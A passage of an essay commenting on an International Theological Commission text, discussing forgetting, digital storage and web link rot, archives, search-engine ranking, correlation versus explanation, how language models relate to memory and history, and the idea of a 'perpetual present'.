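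Friedrich Nietzsche made the classic case for forgetting in *On the Uses and Disadvantages of History for Life* (1874). He imagines a man who cannot forget anything, and who would therefore see everything dissolve into a stream of change and hardly dare to lift a finger. Animals can live almost without memory, Nietzsche says, but nothing can live without forgetting. A person or a people needs a limited horizon to act, and how much of the past they can absorb depends on their strength. He complained that the educated Germans of his day knew too much history to achieve anything important themselves.

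Jorge Luis Borges turned the idea into a story, "Funes the Memorious" (1942), about a young man who remembers every leaf on every tree he has seen. Funes needs a whole day to recall a day, and the narrator suspects that he is not very good at thinking, because thinking means ignoring differences. In 2006 the psychologists Elizabeth Parker, Larry Cahill and James McGaugh described a real woman a little like him, who could recall what she had done on almost any date since her teens and found it a burden. The neuroscientists Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued in *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (2017) that forgetting is useful for much the reason Borges gives. A brain that loses details can keep the general pattern and is less likely to act on outdated information.

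Viktor Mayer-Schönberger applied the argument to digital technology in *Delete* (2009). For most of history, he points out, forgetting was the default because keeping a record took effort and money. Cheap storage, easy search and worldwide networks have now made keeping everything easier than deciding what to throw away. One of his cases is Andrew Feldmar, a Vancouver psychotherapist in his sixties who drove to the American border in 2006 to pick up a friend. A guard searched for his name online and found an article in which Feldmar mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s. The officials questioned him for hours and barred him from the country.

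Feldmar and everyone who knew him had put the episode behind them, but the search engine presented it as if the forty years since had not passed. This is close to what the Commission fears when it writes of different times moving into "the space of an indefinite contemporaneity". The Commission tends to speak of a loss, however, while the cause here is an excess of kept material, which calls for a different remedy. Mayer-Schönberger wanted files to carry expiry dates. Urging people to remember more will not help a society that keeps too much, unless they also get help selecting what to keep.

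The argument has limits, because computers also lose data. Disks fail, companies close services, and web pages disappear in large numbers. Engineers also build forgetting in, for instance in caches that discard the data that has gone unused longest. But most files lack the range of states between kept and lost that people know from their own memory, where a name may come back an hour too late or the smell of a particular soap may bring back a summer.

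Forgetting also has moral consequences, because when the living select what to remember, they favour what suits them. The theologian Philipp Stoellger asks what would count as good forgetting. He suggests that forgetting evil may itself be an evil, but he also considers whether memory requires forgetting. Metz would have stressed the first point, because victims are the people most easily forgotten.

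The German scholar Aleida Assmann draws a distinction that deals with this better than the Commission's. In *Erinnerungsräume* (1999), she separates functional memory, which a group selects, values and uses to orient itself towards the future, from storage memory, which holds everything that has lost its connection with the present. The first corresponds roughly to the Commission's living memory and the second to its stored data. But Assmann treats storage memory as a reserve from which later generations can renew or correct what they remember. A plantation's account books, for example, listed people as property and did nothing for their memory at the time, but a century and a half later their descendants can find their names there.

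### Do AI systems remember?

The Commission's sentence describes a database quite well but fits the language models behind today's chatbots much less well, because these mostly do not work by looking things up. A developer trains such a model by having it predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text and adjusting billions of numbers after each attempt. The trained model consists of those numbers and contains no library of documents. Many products add a search tool, but the model itself builds its answers piece by piece.

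Most of what a language model takes from its training is pattern, though it also stores some text word for word. It can probably reproduce Psalm 23 ("The Lord is my shepherd") perfectly, because the text occurs thousands of times in its training material. If asked for an obscure Victorian hymn, it may produce convincing lines that are not in the hymn. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early model, to reproduce hundreds of passages word for word, including people's names and telephone numbers.

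Human memory reconstructs the past more than it replays it. In *Remembering* (1932), the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett described having English readers retell a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", after increasingly long intervals. They shortened it, dropped what puzzled them and replaced unfamiliar details with familiar ones, turning canoes into boats, for example. A chatbot makes the same sort of mistake when it turns an odd historical episode into a conventional one.

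Metz's reason fails here too, because neural networks can forget. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As it learned to add two, it lost the ability to add one. Engineers have been working since then to stop networks from overwriting what they have learned.

Language models even have something like Augustine's expectation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a model's internal activity as it wrote rhyming couplets. They could detect candidates for the second line's rhyme before the model began that line, and when they suppressed the planned word, the model wrote a line leading to a different one. Both the earlier words and the planned ending shape the word the model is producing, which resembles, at least in outline, Augustine's example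 of a man halfway through reciting a psalm.

Assistants have also begun to keep memories of their users. OpenAI started testing this in ChatGPT in February 2024, and in April 2025 it extended the feature to draw more broadly on a user's past conversations. Typically the model itself does not change. Software saves notes or searches old conversations, then gives the model the relevant text along with the new question. Such software has to select what to retrieve. Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in *Generative Agents* (2023), filled a simulated town with 25 characters, each with a diary of everything it had observed. To decide what a character should recall, the program added three scores: how recently the character had recalled an entry, how important the entry was, and how closely it matched the present situation. The recency score fell over time, so old and trivial events became less likely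 to be recalled unless the present situation made them relevant.

Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant in March that her father has died, and in June it leaves Father's Day out of a list of dates she might want to plan for. On a purely practical reading of §67, the assistant has remembered, because it recovered something from the past and acted differently because of it.

The Commission does not intend a practical reading, since the same paragraph says that people take up time through "an intelligent and spiritual interiority". In §41 it contrasts machine computation with an intelligence that lives in a body and with knowledge passed between generations. The assistant has a note about the father's death, but it has not lost a father, and no event divides its own life, if the word applies, into before and after. It also has nothing to hope for, and the Commission never separates memory from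 hope.

It is reasonable to distinguish human memory from computer storage on the grounds that computers have no inner life to which the past could belong, but §68 makes a different distinction, that computers merely store data. The claim about storage can be checked by looking at how computers work, and it is largely false for language models. The claim about inner life is philosophical, and a philosopher who defines remembering by what a system does would reject it. The Commission asserts it in §67 without arguing for it there.

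The Commission's argument about culture doesn't depend on whether machines can remember. Even if a machine could remember the miner's brother in the fullest sense, the miner's grandchildren would still not remember him. Living memory depends on whether people keep remembering when a machine stores the information for them, and psychologists have collected some evidence on this.

### What people remember when a machine keeps it

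The best-known study is *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. In one of its four experiments, people typed forty pieces of trivia into a computer, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. Those who expected it to be saved recalled less afterwards, and being told to try to remember made no significant difference. In another experiment, people remembered the folder in which the computer had saved a statement better than the statement itself. *Google Effects on Memory* concludes that the internet has become a partner in memory, which people rely on to store facts while they remember where to find them.

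Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with larger samples and confirmed 13 of them. An experiment from Sparrow's paper was among the eight that failed. In the original, hard questions seemed to make people think of computers, so that they were slower to name the colour in which words like "Google" appeared. Critics often cite the failure as a refutation of the whole paper, but Camerer's team did not test its finding about saved and erased facts, which has had a mixed but better record. Joyce Schooler and Benjamin Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved information less well if they had reason to trust the saving process. This is reasonable, since they could expect to find the information again.

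A meta-analysis by Chen Gong and Yang Yang (2024) supports a link between heavy reliance on internet search and weaker memory for the information found. The link was stronger for phones than for computers, and weaker among people who already knew a good deal about the subject. The combined studies use quite different measures, so the existence of some effect is better established than its size. The finding about prior knowledge is still of interest to the Commission, because it suggests that people who already know a subject lose the least memory by relying on stored information.

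Saving information on a machine can also help people remember new information. Storm and Stone (2015) asked people to study one file of words and then another. Those who had saved the first file before opening the second remembered the second better, presumably because they no longer had to keep the first in mind. Similarly, a historian who trusts her notes has more attention to give the next document.

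In an experiment by Linda Henkel (2014), students toured an art museum and were told to photograph some objects and only look at others. The next day, they remembered fewer of the objects they had photographed whole than of those they had only looked at, and fewer details about them. This disadvantage disappeared when they had zoomed in on one part of an object, which suggests that relying on the camera instead of looking closely did more harm than taking the photograph.

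In footnote 57, to §46, the Commission refers to "various recent studies by MIT" but names just one, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues. They recruited 54 adults from universities around Boston and divided them into three groups of 18, which wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Each person wrote three essays in separate twenty-minute sessions while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Eighteen of them came back for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users and the unaided writers switched conditions.

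The unaided writers showed the most widespread connections between brain regions and the ChatGPT users the weakest. The result on memory is easier to interpret. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with two in each of the other groups. The gap narrowed in later sessions, when participants could expect the question. Many ChatGPT users also felt the essay was only partly theirs.

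Critics, among them Milan Stanković and colleagues, have questioned the paper's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and the way it reports its results. The weakest part is the fourth session, the basis for the idea of a "cognitive debt" that builds up over time. It compared nine people with nine others, and the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time while the others had practised three times. Weaker brain connections may also just mean less effort, as they might in someone who uses a calculator. Kosmyna's team asked journalists not to write that ChatGPT makes people stupid. The ChatGPT users' failure to quote their own essays, however, does not depend on the brain recordings. It is what one would expect from the Commission's distinction between living memory and stored data, since the complete essays could be retrieved but their writers did not have them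 in mind.

Other trials had similar results. André Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned 120 Brazilian undergraduates to study a topic with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the other group 68.5%. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those who worked by hand, but participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code.

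Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils in a Turkish secondary school. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than the control group in an exam without it. The harm largely disappeared among pupils who used a version that gave hints but withheld the answers. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than in a class built around active learning. The same technology can replace the effort of remembering or prompt it, depending on its design. Such exceptions support the Commission's cautious verb, "tends", more than the flat contrast between machines that store and people who remember.

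These experiments concern trivia, museum exhibits, computer code, essays and other school or university work, over periods from minutes to a few months. None of them studied how people remember a grandfather or a war. The closest link to that kind of memory is an older idea of Wegner's, which the Google study drew on. He observed that couples and close colleagues divide the work of remembering, so that one knows the birthdays and the other knows how the boiler works. Families have likewise always relied on one person, often a grandmother, to remember much of their past, and most of the other members could not have passed a test on it.

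So relying on an outside memory is nothing new, and by itself it does a family no harm. But the grandmother did more than answer questions. She chose when to tell the children about the harvest of 1951, told them even when they would rather have been outside, and noticed if they got it wrong. People find a story in an archive only if they look for it, and a child who has never heard of the harvest will not search for it.

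## How digital systems keep, rank and explain the past

The International Theological Commission assumes in §68 that people can retrieve stored data "at any time" and that the internet orders information by probability instead of explaining it. In §46 the Commission complains more broadly that people now look for correlations and success rates where they used to develop theories.

Much of the recent past, however, is no longer available. In §35, the Commission more accurately calls the mass of online data "constantly revisable and therefore fluid".

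### What the web loses and what archives save

The Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement of how many web pages disappear. It sampled 999,989 pages, about 91,000 from each year between 2013 and 2023, from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies large parts of the web. In October and November 2023, a program tried to open every page. A quarter no longer worked, including 38% of those from 2013 and about one in five of those from 2021. Most of the missing pages were on websites that still worked, but for 9% of the sample the whole site had disappeared.

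The team used a cautious method, counting a page as lost only if the site's address had ceased to exist or the server returned one of nine definite error codes. A page that opened but now showed something quite different counted as surviving, and such changes are common. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) describes research on the web references in theses, in which 23% of the links were dead and the content behind about half had changed. On the other hand, a random sample gives a shop's page for a discontinued kettle the same weight as a report on a flood, although losing the shop's page would matter to few people.

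Pew also tracked 4.8 million posts on Twitter, now X, in the spring of 2023. By mid-June, 18% of all the posts and nearly half of those in Turkish were no longer public. The posts dated from the months between Turkey's major earthquake and its presidential election. Some of the missing posts were probably spam, since accounts that had never changed the default profile picture lost more than half of theirs, but historians of that spring will still have an incomplete record.

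Smaller communities also lose their online records. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) begins with the Pakistan Embassy's school in Tehran, which changed its principal, building and web address within about two years of the writer's leaving. The contents of the old site disappeared in the move. The loss seems to have been unintentional, so the writer proposes only that people who maintain websites should routinely save copies.

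A dead page may survive as a copy elsewhere. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, has saved web pages since 1996 and shows them to the public through its Wayback Machine. *Pew Research on Link Rot* (2024) criticises Pew for describing the decay without acknowledging any of the decades of work against it. For the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), Sawood Alam, who leads research on the Wayback Machine, looked up all 5.4 million addresses in Pew's data, which include links from news, government and Wikipedia pages. About a quarter were dead, but the Archive had copies of more than half of these, so only one address in ten was lost.

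Older pages were less likely to have been saved. The Archive had copies of 38% of the dead pages from 2013, which leaves nearly a quarter of all that year's pages dead and with no copy there. (The Internet Archive's *FAQ Publishers Blocking the Wayback Machine* says 15% of the vanished pages were rescued, but 15% is the share of all pages from 2013, including those still online.) The results for recent years overstate the Archive's coverage, as Alam acknowledges, because it has taken in recent data from Common Crawl, the source of Pew's sample. Another 18% of the addresses still work but have no copy, so the survival of their contents depends entirely on their owners.

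The Archive also copies popular sites more often and more completely than others. According to *PixelConfig* (2026), this is probably because its crawlers, the programs that find and copy pages, discover new pages largely by following links. The Archive is therefore less likely to save a parish newsletter that nobody links to than a celebrity's home page.

Many older records are now online. FamilySearch, a genealogical organisation that belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, finished digitising its 2.4 million rolls of microfilm in 2021. The Library of Congress offers more than 20 million pages of old American newspapers for free. A woman in Buenos Aires may now be able to read the baptismal register of her great-grandfather's village in Piedmont at home, while her parents would have had to write to the priest or cross the Atlantic. The Commission does not mention this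 gain in §68, though it directly affects whether people can recover the past.

The gain is uneven, however, because people use what is easy to reach. In *Illusionary Order* (2013), the historian Ian Milligan counted newspaper citations in Canadian doctoral theses. After the *Toronto Star* put a searchable archive online, citations of it rose roughly tenfold between 1998 and 2010, far more than citations of newspapers that researchers still had to read on microfilm.

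### Deleted pages and blocked archives

Neglect causes much of the loss, but people also remove records on purpose. In 2025 the US Defense Department deleted thousands of pages honouring women and minorities, after President Trump ordered an end to the government's diversity programmes. The deleted pages included some about the Navajo Code Talkers, who sent messages in their own language in the Second World War. Tang (2025) reported in *Pentagon restores histories of Navajo Code Talkers, other Native veterans* that the department restored some of this material days after tribes condemned its removal, and that officials called the deletion an error.

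A Pentagon webpage on the baseball player Jackie Robinson's military service was missing one morning and back by the afternoon, according to CBS News' *Pentagon removes, then restores webpage on Jackie Robinson's military career*. An unnamed official quoted by Louisville Public Media (2025) admitted the review had been too hasty. Staff had searched for words such as "gay" and so flagged pictures of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

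Reporters could describe the missing Robinson page because the Internet Archive had a record of it. Libraries and research organisations had also been copying government websites before and after the election, as they do every four years. By February 2025, with a third of the work still to do, they had collected more than 100 million pages, according to the Internet Archive's *Update on the 2024/2025 End of Term Web Archive* (2025). But archiving a page does not by itself get it restored to a government website. The Navajo pages came back after people whose living memory included the Code Talkers objected to their disappearance. This is good evidence for the Commission's view that records need people who remember, and equally that those people benefit from having records.

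The archives themselves now face resistance from news publishers, who fear that AI companies will train their models on archived articles without paying. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, examined the website files that set out what crawlers may copy. In January they found 241 news sites that turned away at least one crawler associated with the Archive. By May the total was 382, of which 342 were local and 93% were in the United States. The count is a better measure of attempts to block the Archive than of their effects, because the Archive denies using one of the crawlers on the list. Some of the increase also comes from sites that the reporters had not checked before.

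In a statement in Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*, The New York Times objects that the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access" to its articles, including to AI companies. This is a real grievance for a business that depends on selling articles, but no publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its work from the Archive. EFF, an American digital rights group, warns that the blocks could "torch decades of historical documentation". That warning is too strong when a publisher only stops new copies, but fairer when old copies also disappear from view. The Guardian, for instance, filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public pages, according to a summary of WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026).

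The blocks could do the most damage in local news. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in New York state, told fellow journalists in a petition that his work depends on archived stories from local papers that have since closed. Big publishers can lose track of their own past material too. Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, recalls a senior researcher at The New York Times telling him that the paper had used material from the site that it could not find in its own archives.

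People can retrieve data "at any time" only while someone pays for the server, leaves the page unchanged and lets others copy it. If this is true, the Commission's worry about forgetting becomes more serious, because a family or town that relies on a website to preserve its past may lose both the memory and the data. The Commission's argument would have been stronger if it had called digital storage fragile.

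### How ranking decides what people see

Whether a reader finds a surviving record usually depends on its ranking. Suppose a woman in Turin searches in August 2026 for "Marcinelle", the Belgian town where a fire in the Bois du Cazier coal mine killed 262 men, more than half of them Italian, on 8 August 1956.

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. Its crawlers copy billions of pages, and it builds an index of the words on them. When someone searches for a word, the engine uses the index to find pages that contain the word or have a related meaning. It then scores these pages, sorts them by score and shows the top few. A page that no crawler has found can't appear in the results, however good it is.

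Popularity affects the scoring in at least two ways. First, PageRank, which Google's founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page described in 1998, scores a page by the links pointing to it. Each linking page divides its own score among the pages it links to, so a link from a prominent page with few other links raises a page's score the most. Second, a system called Navboost, revealed by testimony in the American government's antitrust case against Google, adjusts results according to what earlier users clicked. It draws on the last thirteen months of clicks, so it no longer uses clicks from 2019.

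A search engine favors recent pages when its software estimates that people want something new. In 2011 Google announced a change intended to show fresher results, which it expected to affect about 35% of searches. Breaking news is the obvious case, but the anniversary of an old event can also lead the engine to favor recent pages, because many people suddenly search for the event and newspapers publish articles about it.

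The table shows how this might work for three pages about Marcinelle. The marks out of ten and the weights are invented, since Google does not publish its own. Normally the match with the query counts for 50% of the score, popularity for 40% and freshness for 10%. In the anniversary week, the match counts for 40%, and popularity and freshness for 30% each.

| Page | Match | Popularity | Freshness | Normal score | Anniversary score |
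|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article | 8 | 9 | 2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Newspaper article from this week | 6 | 6 | 10 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| A miner's daughter's page from 2004, with testimony from survivors | 10 | 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 4.3 |

The newspaper article moves above the encyclopedia in the anniversary week. The daughter's page ranks last both times, although it matches the query best. Ranking last would hardly matter among three pages, but almost nobody would see her page if it ranked last among three thousand.

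Social media feeds usually give more weight to recency. Reddit, a discussion site, once published the code for its "hot" ranking, which takes the base-10 logarithm of a post's net votes and adds the time of posting, in seconds, divided by 45,000. A post therefore needs ten times as many votes to make up for being twelve and a half hours older. A fifty-hour-old post with 10,000 votes ranks level with a new post with one vote. Under this formula, a careful essay on Marcinelle, however popular, disappears from the top within days.

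High rankings also sustain themselves. In *In Google We Trust* (2007), Bing Pan and colleagues secretly reversed the order of Google's results for some students and found that they still tended to click near the top, even though the better results were now lower down. Any system that learns from clicks will then treat those clicks as evidence of quality. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts had shown in 2006 how much chance can affect what becomes popular in this way. In their experiment, more than 14,000 people listened to unknown songs in separate online groups, and each group saw only its own download counts. Different songs became hits in different groups, though the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

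AI systems that choose between sources can be biased towards recent ones even when the date has nothing to do with quality. Hanpei Fang and colleagues (2025) had seven language models rank the same passages of text without dates and then with made-up publication dates. All the models moved passages with recent dates upwards. The average date of the top ten shifted forward by up to 4.8 years, and one passage moved 95 places. Only the dates had changed, so the comparison isolates their effect, but the passages answered general search queries, not questions specifically about history.

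Some evidence suggests, however, that links can lead people from a present event to past ones. Ruth García-Gavilanes and colleagues, in *The Memory Remains* (2017), studied visits to Wikipedia articles about plane crashes. After a new crash, readers also visited articles about earlier ones. On average, these older articles together gained more visits than the article about the new crash received.

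Ranking can also cause records to disappear. The Week's *How the internet is disappearing before our eyes* cites the journalist Simon Brew, who believes many sites delete old material to do better in Google's results. In 2023 the technology site CNET removed thousands of old articles for this purpose, according to the news site Gizmodo. Google publicly objected that deleting pages merely because they are old does not help, so readers may have lost part of CNET's archive without any improvement in its ranking.

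All this fits poorly with the Commission's description of technology as making "all times contemporary". A database may hold records from 1956 and 2026 together, but most people reach them through systems that sort by time and popularity, often favouring the present. People may well end up shut into the present, as the Commission fears, but because older material is far down the list, not because all periods are equally close.

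### Whether correlation replaces explanation

The Commission is right that search engines work with probabilities, but the way a system arranges information does not show that its users have stopped asking why. Search software estimates which page a user is likely to find useful, and does not separately test whether the page explains anything. A library catalogue does not explain anything either. It lists where the books on the First World War are shelved, and the explanations are in the books. Similarly, a search for the causes of that war leads to many pages of argument about them.

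A few people have gone further and argued that explanation is out of date. Chris Anderson, then editor of the magazine *Wired*, made the best-known case in *The End of Theory* (2008). He argued that scientists traditionally propose a model of how something works and then test it because data used to be scarce. Once data was plentiful, he wrote, "correlation is enough," and computers could find the patterns without a model. His examples included Google's translation software, which had learned from translated texts without being taught grammar.

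§46 reads almost like a summary of Anderson's essay in *Wired*, though the Commission does not cite it. Anderson meant the essay as a provocation, but §46 presents similar ideas as a description of how people now use knowledge. Anderson's view was not the general one even at Google. He had quoted Peter Norvig, the company's director of research, as saying that people could increasingly succeed without models, but Norvig replied that he had said no such thing and thought the idea silly.

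Google's own Flu Trends project, launched in 2008, soon showed the problem. It estimated the spread of influenza from what people searched for. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that it had overestimated the disease in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Its developers had started from 50 million search terms and kept those that best matched past flu figures. They had to remove terms about high-school basketball, which matched because Americans play it during the flu season. They recognized these terms as irrelevant from what they already knew about basketball and flu, not from the correlation.

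More data would not have solved the problem. In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2017), Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo used Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics about patterns that must appear in anything large enough. For example, any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Calude and Longo proved that a sufficiently large database must likewise contain regular patterns, even if its entries are random. Collecting more data therefore also produces more meaningless patterns.

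Historical explanations need more than correlation. In *The Book of Why* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie distinguish between seeing that two things go together, knowing what would happen if someone intervened, and knowing what would have happened if things had gone differently. Historians constantly make claims of the last kind. For example, the claim that poor fire protection killed the men at Marcinelle implies that more of them would have lived with better protection. A record of what happened cannot settle this without an understanding of how fires spread in mines.

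Correlations often give historians something new to explain. Sara Klingenstein, Tim Hitchcock and Simon DeDeo (2014) used a computer to compare the language in digitised records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, between 1760 and 1913. They found that the language of trials for violent and non-violent crimes gradually grew more different, too slowly for anyone at the time to notice. To explain this change, they still needed an older theory, the sociologist Norbert Elias's account of how European societies came to control violence.

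### What language models know about history

The Commission's complaint applies better to chatbots than to search engines, because a chatbot writes the account of the past itself and may blend several pages into one confidently worded paragraph. A reader using a search engine can still compare those pages, even if it ranks them badly.

Early results depended heavily on the test. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model had earned the top grade in the American school examination on US history. The HiST-LLM benchmark, which Jakob Hauser and colleagues presented in 2024, was much harder. They built it from Seshat, a database in which scholars record evidence on some 600 past societies. A model might have to say whether a society had professional soldiers at a certain time, choosing between present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent. The last two were for cases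 where experts could only infer the answer. The best of seven models, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the stronger models did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa.

One of the model's mistakes was to attribute a standing army to ancient Egypt in a period when it had none. Maria del Rio-Chanona, one of the researchers, suspected that the training data contained so much about the armies of other ancient empires, such as Persia, that the model extended the pattern to Egypt. The Commission's description is accurate here, since the model was relying on what usually occurs together.

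Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues (2023) had already measured the effect of such repetition. For each of a set of trivia questions, they counted the relevant documents in a model's training data. One large model answered about a quarter of the questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than half when there were around ten thousand. Popularity therefore affects a model's answers as well as a search engine's results. A model will answer questions about a massacre that newspapers covered for years more accurately than questions about one whose survivors could not write.

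Later tests were harder. HistBench (2025), by Jiahao Qiu and colleagues, has 414 questions, many about manuscripts, images or texts in little-read languages. GPT-4o with web search answered less than 20% correctly. The team also built a system around the same model with tools for reading documents and searching scholarly literature, and it answered about 28% correctly at the first attempt. Companies have since replaced all these models with much stronger ones, so the scores do not show what AI can do at the end of 2026. Many current chatbots also search the web before answering, which helps with obscure facts but makes their answers depend on search rankings again.

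AI systems in 2026 produce long mathematical proofs step by step, and proof-checking software confirms them, which makes it harder to defend the idea that machines only find correlations. But proving theorems is different from understanding history, because each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program can check it without knowing anything about the world. Historians have no such rules for deciding why the men died at Marcinelle.

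The fire began when a lift cage started moving with a coal wagon sticking out of it, and the wagon tore through an oil pipe and electric cables. That is a good answer for an engineer, but someone else may want to know why the mine was so badly protected, or why so many of the dead were Italian, which leads back to a 1946 agreement under which Italy sent workers to Belgium and Belgium sold coal to Italy. A historian has to decide which of these questions matter, compare witnesses who contradict one another, and judge what the managers and miners knew that morning. A language model may be able to write a good account of all this, but no proof checker could confirm it, so readers would still have to examine the sources and argue about what they show.

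In §66 the Commission wants people to look beyond the origin and "proximate causes" of events to their "ultimate purpose", so even a complete causal account would not satisfy it. People can use search engines and chatbots to find out what others have believed about that purpose, but they can also do this in a library. Most academic historians had stopped trying to say what the purpose of events is long before the internet, so computers can hardly be the main reason many people no longer ask.

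## A present without past or future

Search rankings that favour recent material may shut people into the present. The International Theological Commission describes another cause in §68. People lose their consciousness of time, it says, because every period is available at once, and they lose the future along with the past. They are left with a "bad infinity", a time that goes on without an end to complete it.

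The Commission gives this argument four sentences and cites nobody for "spatialisation" or "bad infinity". Philosophers have long used both ideas, and their usage helps explain what the theologians probably mean.

### How times lose their order

In *Time and Free Will* (1889), the French philosopher Henri Bergson objected to spatialisation, the habit of treating different times as if they lay side by side. He argued that people picture time as a line of points that an onlooker could survey all at once, but that they experience moments as running into one another like the notes of a melody, each of which sounds as it does because of the notes before it. Bergson thought that counting, language and practical life encouraged spatialisation, so by his account the habit long predates computers.

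A teenager who hears Neil Young's "Southern Man" and Lynyrd Skynyrd's "Sweet Home Alabama" on a shuffled streaming playlist, for example, may like them equally without realising that one is a reply to the other. Young's song, released in 1970, attacked racism in the American South. Lynyrd Skynyrd answered in 1974 with "Sweet Home Alabama", which mentions Young by name.

The teenager can easily look up the dates, and digital records are often better dated than paper ones. A phone records when a photograph was taken to the second, while a shoebox of family prints may include a wedding that nobody can date to within ten years. Digital storage therefore preserves the sequence of events very well, but it doesn't by itself show whether one event was a response to another or was caused by it. The Commission's claim is plausible if "consciousness of time" means understanding such connections, but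 not if it means knowing what came first.

Living memory is not strictly chronological either. In a 1976 essay, the German historian Reinhart Koselleck called a person's experience a space because many layers of earlier time are present in it together. He borrowed a comparison with a washing machine, where different pieces of laundry appear behind the glass door while the whole load stays in the drum. Similarly, an old man talking about his life may jump from the army to his schooldays and back. But he can explain to a confused grandchild what led to what, so putting the times side by side has not destroyed their connection for him.

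The Commission also writes of a "reduction of experience to the fleeting moment". Suppose a commuter reads on her phone that dockworkers have gone on strike. The strike has a past, perhaps a broken agreement from 2019, and a future, perhaps a vote next week. If she sees only the headline, between others about a flood and a film star's divorce, she learns that the strike is happening but not what led to it or what may follow. Newspaper readers have skimmed headlines this way for well over a century, though a phone offers far more of them.

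The phrase "bad infinity" comes from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. In his *Science of Logic* (1812–16), it means a process that continues without end and is never complete. Someone who is counting can always add one, but each new number is as finite as the last. Hegel also used the example of the fraction 2/7, which as a decimal is 0.285714285714…. However many digits a person writes down, some are still missing, whereas "2/7" expresses the whole value at once. He thought a true infinity would be complete in a similar way.

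A social media feed continues indefinitely, like the decimal. Whereas a newspaper has a last page, a feed loads more posts whenever the reader nears the bottom, so people stop because they are tired or busy, not because they have finished. In §73, the Commission distinguishes the end of history, meaning its goal, from its mere conclusion. Making feeds stop after an hour would therefore not satisfy the Commission, because it would give them a conclusion but still no goal.

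It is less clear that everything without a final goal is bad. Friends don't meet to complete their friendship, and a family that cooks the same dish every Easter isn't working towards a last one. Such practices can satisfy people each time, even if they continue indefinitely. When the Commission calls history without a final goal a bad infinity, it has to assume that history as a whole needs completing. Many readers who share its worry about feeds will not accept that assumption.

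### Diagnoses from before the smartphone

The American critic Fredric Jameson described almost the same condition in a 1982 lecture, "Postmodernism and Consumer Society". He said that contemporary society "has begun to live in a perpetual present", and suggested that the news media help people forget by pushing recent events into the distant past as quickly as possible. In *Postmodernism* (1991) he added that space had replaced time as the dominant category in daily life and culture. This makes him a likely source for the Commission's "spatialisation", directly or through other writers.

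One of Jameson's examples is the nostalgia film, such as *American Graffiti* (1973), which recreates the cars, clothes and music of an earlier period. He believed such films turn the past into a style and so take the place of real history. A phone filter that makes a new photograph look forty years old does something similar. But Jameson, a Marxist, attributed the loss of real history to a stage of capitalism in which companies operate worldwide and culture becomes a commodity.

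The American historian Christopher Lasch, whom the Commission cites in footnote 71, argued in *The Minimal Self* (1984) that people who expect disaster live one day at a time, as survivors do. They avoid looking back, and they look ahead mainly to protect themselves. Lasch had in mind the nuclear arms race, crime and economic decline as well as mass consumption. The Commission clearly draws on him in §69, where it describes people who feel "besieged" by vast systems and withdraw into a small, protected life, but it makes complex technology the main threat.

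The French historian François Hartog called the condition "presentism" in *Regimes of Historicity* (2003), which asks how societies in different periods relate past, present and future. Europeans once looked to the past for examples to follow. From about the French Revolution, they looked to the future and judged both the present and the past in its name. Hartog thinks this confidence in the future weakened in the 1970s, with the oil crisis and mass unemployment, and that the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989 is a convenient date for its end. Since then, the present has been the main point of reference.

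Hartog sees the growing enthusiasm for heritage, anniversaries and museums as a symptom of presentism. He argues that people who no longer trust the future try to preserve everything and use the past to meet present needs. If he is right, the Commission can't assume that more remembrance is a sign of recovery. The residents of a town could restore its old mill and hold a festival there every summer without having any idea what they want the town to become.

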